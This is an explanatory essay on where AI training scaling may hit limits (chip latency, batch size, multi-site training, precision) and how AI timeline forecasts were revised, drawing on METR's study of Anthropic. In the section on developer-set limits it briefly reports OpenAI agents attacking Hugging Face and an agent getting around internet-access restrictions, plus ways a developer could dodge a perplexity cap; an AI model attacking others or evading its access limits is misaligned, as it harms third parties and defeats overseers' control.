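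Between servers, the problem is worse, because a server's network link carries about one-thirtieth as much data per second as its memory. A given batch and model can be split into only so many pieces that are each large enough to keep a server busy. For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens and a model of 100 layers, the paper's simplified formulas give a limit of about 2.4 million H100s, which could train a model of 12 trillion parameters using 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

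The full simulation gives the same figure for H100s. It defines the threshold as the point where chips fall below 80% of the efficiency one chip can sustain alone. The threshold was 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the V100, an older Nvidia chip, and 3 × 10²⁸ for the A100, the H100's immediate predecessor. The H100 has a slightly lower threshold than the A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its links did.

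Training can continue past this point at a rising price. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall by roughly the cube root or fourth root of the increase in the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. This is an economic limit as defined here, and it is untested.

### The shortest possible training step

A second threshold, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, is absolute because some training steps must happen in sequence, however many chips the developer has. A layer cannot start until the previous one has finished, and the next batch cannot start until the model has learned from the last one. Each step takes a minimum time. On an A100, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and sending the result to other chips takes a similar time. The researchers allowed 9 microseconds for the two together.

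Let k be the number of layers, b the number of tokens in a batch and τ the minimum delay. Every layer in their model needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so a batch takes at least 4 × k × τ. A compute-optimal model with N parameters reads 20 × N tokens, or 20 × N / b batches. The run must therefore last at least

t = 80 × N × k × τ / b

Solving for N gives the largest model that can finish in time t. Its training compute is 6 × N × 20N, which comes to

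C = 0.019 × (b × t / (k × τ))²

With 100 layers, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches of 4 million tokens, enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters. Because the expression in brackets is squared, small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot.

| Change | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Batches twice as large | 9 × 10³¹ |
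| Half as many layers | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Nine months instead of three | 2 × 10³² |
| One-tenth of the delay | 2 × 10³³ |

Epoch's 2024 analysis gives a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, which agrees with the estimate above. This is weak confirmation, because both estimates use measurements by the same author and the agreement is partly luck. The table below compares the simple case above with one of Epoch's examples. The number of layers in Epoch's column follows from its other figures.

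| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 4 million | 60 million |
| Layers | 100 | about 830 |
| Minimum delay per layer and batch | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds |
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months |
| Largest run | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Epoch assumes larger batches and a longer run, which raise the limit about 2,000-fold, but also a deeper model and longer delays, which lower it almost 800-fold. Either analysis could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the limit has not been tested.

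### Larger batches and longer runs

The formula rewards larger batches, but they stop helping at some point. A batch is a sample of the training text, from which the training algorithm estimates how to change each parameter. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, until more precision hardly matters. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the improvement from one step is

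ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

ΔL_max is the improvement per step from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size gives half of ΔL_max. A batch ten times as large gives 91%, so each step uses ten times as much text and compute for less than twice the progress.

The critical batch size grows as the model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take a larger sample to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows as the sixth root of training compute, or about 1.5 times for each tenfold increase. DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, or about 2.1 times. Using DeepSeek's rate raises the efficiency threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the higher threshold rather optimistic, because many of DeepSeek's models were small for the amount of text they were trained on.

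OpenAI is also rumoured to have used batches of up to 60 million tokens for GPT-4, and Epoch adopted that figure. If such batches were efficient, the threshold calculated with 4 million tokens is about 200 times too low. The largest efficient batch size is therefore the most important number in the argument, and only leading developers know it.

Longer runs are a surer way to raise the thresholds. Tripling the length of a run raises both ninefold, which would move the efficiency threshold to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of run Epoch projected for 2030. Runs are unlikely to get much longer than nine months, for the reason given in the previous section.

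Shallower models might help too. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from some trained models with little loss of performance, but it is less clear that a developer could leave those layers out from the start. The effect of better hardware is more predictable, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to add at most two orders of magnitude.

### Training across several sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can connect several. Chips within a site exchange results at every layer, but sites need to do so only once per batch if each has a full copy of the model. Epoch AI analysed an extreme case in which an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connects data centres across the US. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and combining the sites' results takes two trips. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million such exchanges. With 60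 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The amount of data is a tighter constraint than the distance. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one 2024 network switch would take about five seconds to pass on the results of each batch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can raise this limit by installing more switches and fibre, which would cost little compared with the chips. Epoch expected 8 to 32 much faster switches between each pair of sites by 2030, raising the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

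These are calculations, and measurements are hard to find. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so the method works at some scale. Transformer describes training across sites as less efficient but doesn't say how much efficiency is lost.

### Sparse models

A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, sends each token to only some of its experts, so it uses a small fraction of its parameters at a time. This saves compute but divides each batch among the experts, so each piece of work is smaller. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the size of the largest efficient training run is inversely proportional to the number of experts and proportional to the square of the batch size. With 64 experts, sparsity therefore raises this limit only if it also allows batches more than eight times as large.

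In the simulations, sparse models raised the threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s and lowered it slightly on V100s. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the increase on H100s delays reaching the threshold by about nine months. Nobody had established how the best batch size changes with the number of experts, so it is uncertain whether sparsity raises or lowers the threshold.

### Lower numerical precision

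Chips can also work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because each number takes half the space, but rounding errors are larger. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposes that training at lower precision acts like removing some of the model's parameters. The paper's fits suggest that training a larger model at lower precision may be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

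This idea gives a simple test of when lower precision stops being worthwhile. If halving the number of bits halves the cost of each operation, a developer can train a model with twice as many parameters for the same money. The change is worthwhile as long as each parameter keeps more than half of its value. If 8-bit training preserves 90% of that value, the larger model is worth 1.8 times the original. If going down to 4 bits then preserved only 40% of the remaining value, that step would be a loss.

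Precision also affects how much training text is useful. Kumar and colleagues found that reducing a model's precision after training does more damage the more text the model was trained on, and that past some point, training on more text makes the reduced-precision model worse. This is a drawback for developers who overtrain small models.

Researchers still disagree about how low precision can go. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the law of Kumar and colleagues fitted poorly when training used very few bits. It proposes a more detailed law, which predicts that in low-precision training itself, more text makes the model worse beyond some point. That point comes later for larger models and higher precision. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) cites successful low-precision training on trillions of tokens, but notes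 that understanding of it is still mostly empirical. The point at which lower precision stops being worthwhile for the largest models is therefore untested.

Even if lower precision works, each halving at most doubles speed, which equals about five months of growth at the present rate. Epoch's forecast for 2030 already included the move from 16 to 8 bits. Lower precision also does not raise the absolute limit, which depends on delays and not on how fast the chips calculate.

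### How far the largest runs are from the thresholds

The largest run in Epoch's records is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra may have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the rough estimate in earlier sections of 40 times GPT-4's compute. The efficiency threshold for a three-month run on H100s is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40 times Grok 4's compute and ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The absolute limit is a thousand times higher than that threshold. The table shows when runs would reach each scale if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

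| Starting point | 2 × 10²⁸ (efficiency falls) | 2 × 10²⁹ (Epoch's ceiling for 2030) | 2 × 10³¹ (absolute limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | late 2027 | spring 2029 | early 2032 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | early 2028 | mid-2029 | mid-2032 |

The estimate for Astra assumes GPT-4 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch's 2024 analysis put the figure nearer 2 × 10²⁵, which would move Astra's first date to autumn 2028.

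Construction plans suggest a similar date for the first threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at 40% of their top speed, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. The largest planned site should have 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected that the largest run could use about 2.5 million within two years. So developers could test the first threshold within about two years, though by then they will have newer chips with faster links, and probably longer runs.

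The date for the absolute limit is much less credible, because developers would run out of money first. At the September 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over $1 trillion, and one of 2 × 10³¹ over $20 trillion. Chips will get cheaper, but probably not fast enough to make that affordable by 2032. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, the last thousandfold increase would take 13 to 17 years instead of about four, and developers would not reach the absolute limit until the 2040s.

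## How forecasts of a slowdown were revised

Some forecasters predict the overall pace of AI progress instead of a single limit. Their estimates combine chips, money, text and algorithms, so a gain in one can offset a shortage of another. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecast dates four times in 20 months and published its reasons.

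### One group's changing dates

In April 2025, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and most AI research later that year. In December 2025, it released a new forecasting model with dates several years later. The dates were later mainly because the group now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less.

The table shows when Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland expected AI to reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each date is a median, so the forecaster thought the milestone was equally likely to come before or after it.

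| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based the April revision mainly on METR's time horizons. New models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which is roughly a third of his revision.

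By August, the group had found a method that depends less on where the finish line is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the factor u by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals of T months. The time left until an Automated Coder is then

months left = T × log₂((u_AC − 1) / (u − 1))

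where u_AC is the speed-up at that point. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for u_AC and five months for T. The gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | May 2029 |
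| 1.04× | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees. The two lowest speed-ups are the ends of the range in a METR study of programmers. METR thought this range was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Even the most pessimistic row gives a date only two years later than the first row, because the formula uses the logarithm of the gain. A larger risk is that the gain stops doubling before it reaches 19.

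The forecasters kept wide margins around these medians. Lifland left a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

In November, the group turned to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who usually gives the earliest dates, had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

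The biggest reason for the change was a METR study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The forecasters inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's August version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a new date. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures in their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027.

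These methods agree fairly well, but most depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect most of them at once. The February date is especially uncertain because it rests on the few simulations that assumed unusually fast progress from the start, and the forecasters have not determined why their model was wrong in the other cases. Much of the revision since 2025 concerns the estimated speed-up from partly automated research, which the group lowered in December 2025 and raised sharply eleven months later.

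### Forecasts of different things

Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are predicting different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass several tests, including a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The harder one requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car.

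| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | easier question | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | harder question | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than top professionals | 2050 |

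The last two dates assume that the event happens before 2100, to which the expert panel gave a median chance of 80%. An expert with both views would put the chance of it happening by 2050 at only 40%. A company could also replace its AI researchers long before AI outperformed the best lawyers, doctors and teachers, so 2027 and 2050 do not strictly contradict each other. But they are hard to reconcile, because AI Futures expects automated research to lead to the other abilities soon afterwards. The institute itself has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

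In a 2026 discussion of his essays on compute, Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because he thinks developers have used up the cheap increases in reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

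Ord and AI Futures disagree mainly about what happens when extra compute becomes expensive. Progress need not slow if AI systems can find better algorithms fast enough. METR has done the most detailed outside study of whether AI systems were already doing this.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal records at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people. The records included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing data and employee surveys. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

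The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. After October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

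METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have kept contributing as much as before, and the additional progress would have come from something else. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to the baseline of 1 gives AI Futures' figure of 1.7, after rounding.

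Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous work contributed little. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, a company would speed up by much less. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster but not the other half, for example because researchers must wait for experiments to finish, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster.

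METR also looked for shortages that might soon slow Anthropic down. It saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. This may be the study's most important result for forecasts of a slowdown, but it is also among the least certain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

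### Reasons for caution

Anthropic had the right to redact the study and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws with Kaplan, defended the redactions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up in detail could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

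Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR implied that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that its own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't see this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

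The index also covers mostly tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the scores may have risen faster than the ability of Anthropic's models to do messy work with no clear answer. METR also noted a possible error in the opposite direction, because growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. METR thought Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the old rate was a quarter below the company's normal rate, the true acceleration would be 1.4 instead of 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

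### Epoch's index for public models

The original index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of models by many developers, shows a different pattern. It estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for every test, so that the expected score is close to

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. Because models overlap in the tests they have taken, the method can compare two models with no test in common. It can also track progress over many years, since harder tests replace easier ones once models reach full marks on them.

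GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the score rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Growth on the public index therefore sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, with little sign that the rate doubled again after October 2025.

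Part of the difference may be due to Anthropic catching up with other developers. If it had been behind and then drew level, its own pace could have doubled without changing the pace of the leading models. The estimate is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included, which fits this explanation.

Unreleased models may explain another part. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so they were missing from public rankings. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration, and METR got a higher figure after adding newer models, Infobae reports. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it.

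Later releases will test METR's estimate. If Anthropic's internal pace has doubled and its models are now among the best, Epoch's index should start to rise much faster than 16 points a year as the company releases them. If Anthropic holds them back for safety reasons, the acceleration will take longer to appear in the public index.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Training compute will probably grow more slowly once developers can no longer increase their spending by 3.5 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated the effect on METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends only on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the amount by which better algorithms multiply its value. Algorithms improve according to

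dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ describes how much more experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom grow equally fast, so A ends up growing λ/β times as fast as E. If compute for experiments and for training grow at the same rate g, then

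growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon. (All growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fivefold yearly growth gives growth of 2.2 times, the square root of five.) Compute therefore counts twice, once in training and once in the search for better algorithms. If its growth rate halves, so does that of the horizon.

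A slowdown delays harder milestones more. Suppose that horizons double every seven months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone expected in 2029 on the old trend would then arrive in 2030, while one expected in 2032 would arrive in 2036. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the projected delay was seven years.

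A test of the theory compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in a family use the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the top. If this bend is real, delays would be longer, and week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

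The evidence is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It rests partly on the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025. Anything else that grew steadily in those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit the same pattern. The paper's data imply that algorithms improved by about 3.5 times a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37 times.

METR found that progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute. The formula could still hold if Anthropic sharply increased its compute for experiments, which the formula also includes. METR's published summary rules out only training compute as the cause.

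### Could automated research make up the difference?

The basic version of this model leaves out researchers, so AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress in it. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version in which research uses both labour and compute. With a labour share of 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the basic version.

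In the same version, with λ/β set to 0.95, if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company can hire people that fast, so nearly all of the growth would have to come from AI.

This is more plausible than it would have seemed in 2025. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within a few months, and doubling every four months would mean eightfold growth in a year. But METR gave those estimates little weight, and AI labour also needs compute. The formula also assumes that clever researchers can always replace some experiments with thought. If some ideas can only be tested in large training runs, extra labour will eventually stop helping, and compute will determine the rate of progress, as in the basic version.

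The forecasts for 2027 differ most on whether labour or experiments are the main constraint on progress. If labour is, AI research assistants could offset a slowdown in compute and even speed progress up. If experiments are, the slowdown Ord forecasts should arrive when spending growth slows, however capable the assistants are. METR could not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which favours the first possibility for the coming year. This is weaker evidence about later years, when Anthropic may have less room to increase its compute.

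### What past success proves

People who expect progress to continue often point out that earlier predictions of a slowdown failed. Laplace's rule of succession can be used to quantify this argument. If an event has happened in all n cases so far, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After three failed predictions, the next would have an 80% chance of failing, and after ten, a 92% chance.

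It is hard to count how many forecasts of a slowdown were right, because failed ones with memorable titles, such as "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", are still discussed while successful ones are easily forgotten. Forecasters who said in 2018 that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months were right. So were those who said in 2024 that OpenAI's pre-training had stalled, at least for its main line of models. Few people remember these as successes because developers found other ways to improve their systems. Any comparison of the two sides' records should also include failed predictions of rapid progress, such as Hinton's about radiologists.

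Some of the cases also share a cause. Investors' willingness to spend far more pushed back the expected limits on money, chips and electricity together, so these three failed predictions mostly reflect one decision. If investors changed their minds, all three limits could return at once.

Another rule of thumb uses a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that, if we know only that something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another Y years is T / (T + Y). The table applies this formula to trends as they stood at the end of 2026.

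| Trend | Age | Chance of two more years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls predictably with scale | 9 years | 82% |
| Epoch's index rises at its faster rate | 2.7 years | 57% |
| Anthropic progresses at about twice its old pace | 1.2 years | 38% |
| OpenAI's losses fall steeply | 0.9 years | 31% |

The rule assumes that we are observing a trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful for trends that attract attention because they have just changed. It is still a useful warning against treating all trends as equally secure. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend mostly on the youngest trends.

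Long trends also end, as computer chips showed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how transistors could get smaller and faster without making chips hotter. A transistor's power consumption is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30% cuts its capacitance by 30% and the square of the voltage by half, and allows the frequency to rise by about 40%. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip uses no more power than before.

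Dennard scaling worked for about three decades but broke down in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. With the voltage fixed, each new generation would have doubled the power used per unit of area, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

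The physics of leakage gave a better hint of when Dennard scaling would end than the trend's thirty years of success, because it involved a quantity that would not shrink along with everything else. Language models have similar fixed quantities, including the unpredictability of text and the minimum delay between chips. Calculations based on these are better evidence about where scaling ends than the number of sceptics who have been wrong. But the end of one trend need not end progress, since computers kept improving by other means after Dennard scaling ended.

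### Limits that developers set themselves

In 2026, developers began to slow some of their training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing the training of its most capable models with tools, after an agent had got around restrictions on internet access.

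On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, while METR was still collecting evidence that his company was accelerating. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

Short pauses have little effect on a long trend. A developer that stops all training for two weeks falls at most about two weeks behind, and less if its researchers keep looking for better algorithms. A lasting slowdown would need a rule about when to stop, and companies may not agree on whether they have reached that point. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low,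 but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

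One problem is that a developer could cheat by making a model give the letter Z a probability of zero. The model would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but a developer could use a subtler one, or have an honest reason to change its tokenizer or training objective. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to inspect training methods and data, and perhaps to train a suspect model further to bring out hidden abilities.

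A cap on perplexity also does not restrict post-training. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and Larsen and colleagues think it could be serious. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable systems despite the cap.

Their other main worry is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in larger models. If a cap lasted a year while algorithms improved 3.5-fold and available training compute grew fivefold, a developer could train with the equivalent of about 17 times as much compute as soon as the cap ended. During that year, the compute needed to reach the cap would fall to less than a third of what it had been, so more developers could reach it. Rivals could also steal the unused algorithms.

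Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare and some of the unused progress might never be released all at once. They would prefer to combine it with limits on algorithmic research and have an independent third party enforce it. If companies adopted these limits, AI Futures' forecast for 2027 would no longer apply, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A flat loss curve would then show that developers were keeping their agreement, so nobody could use it to judge whether scaling still worked.
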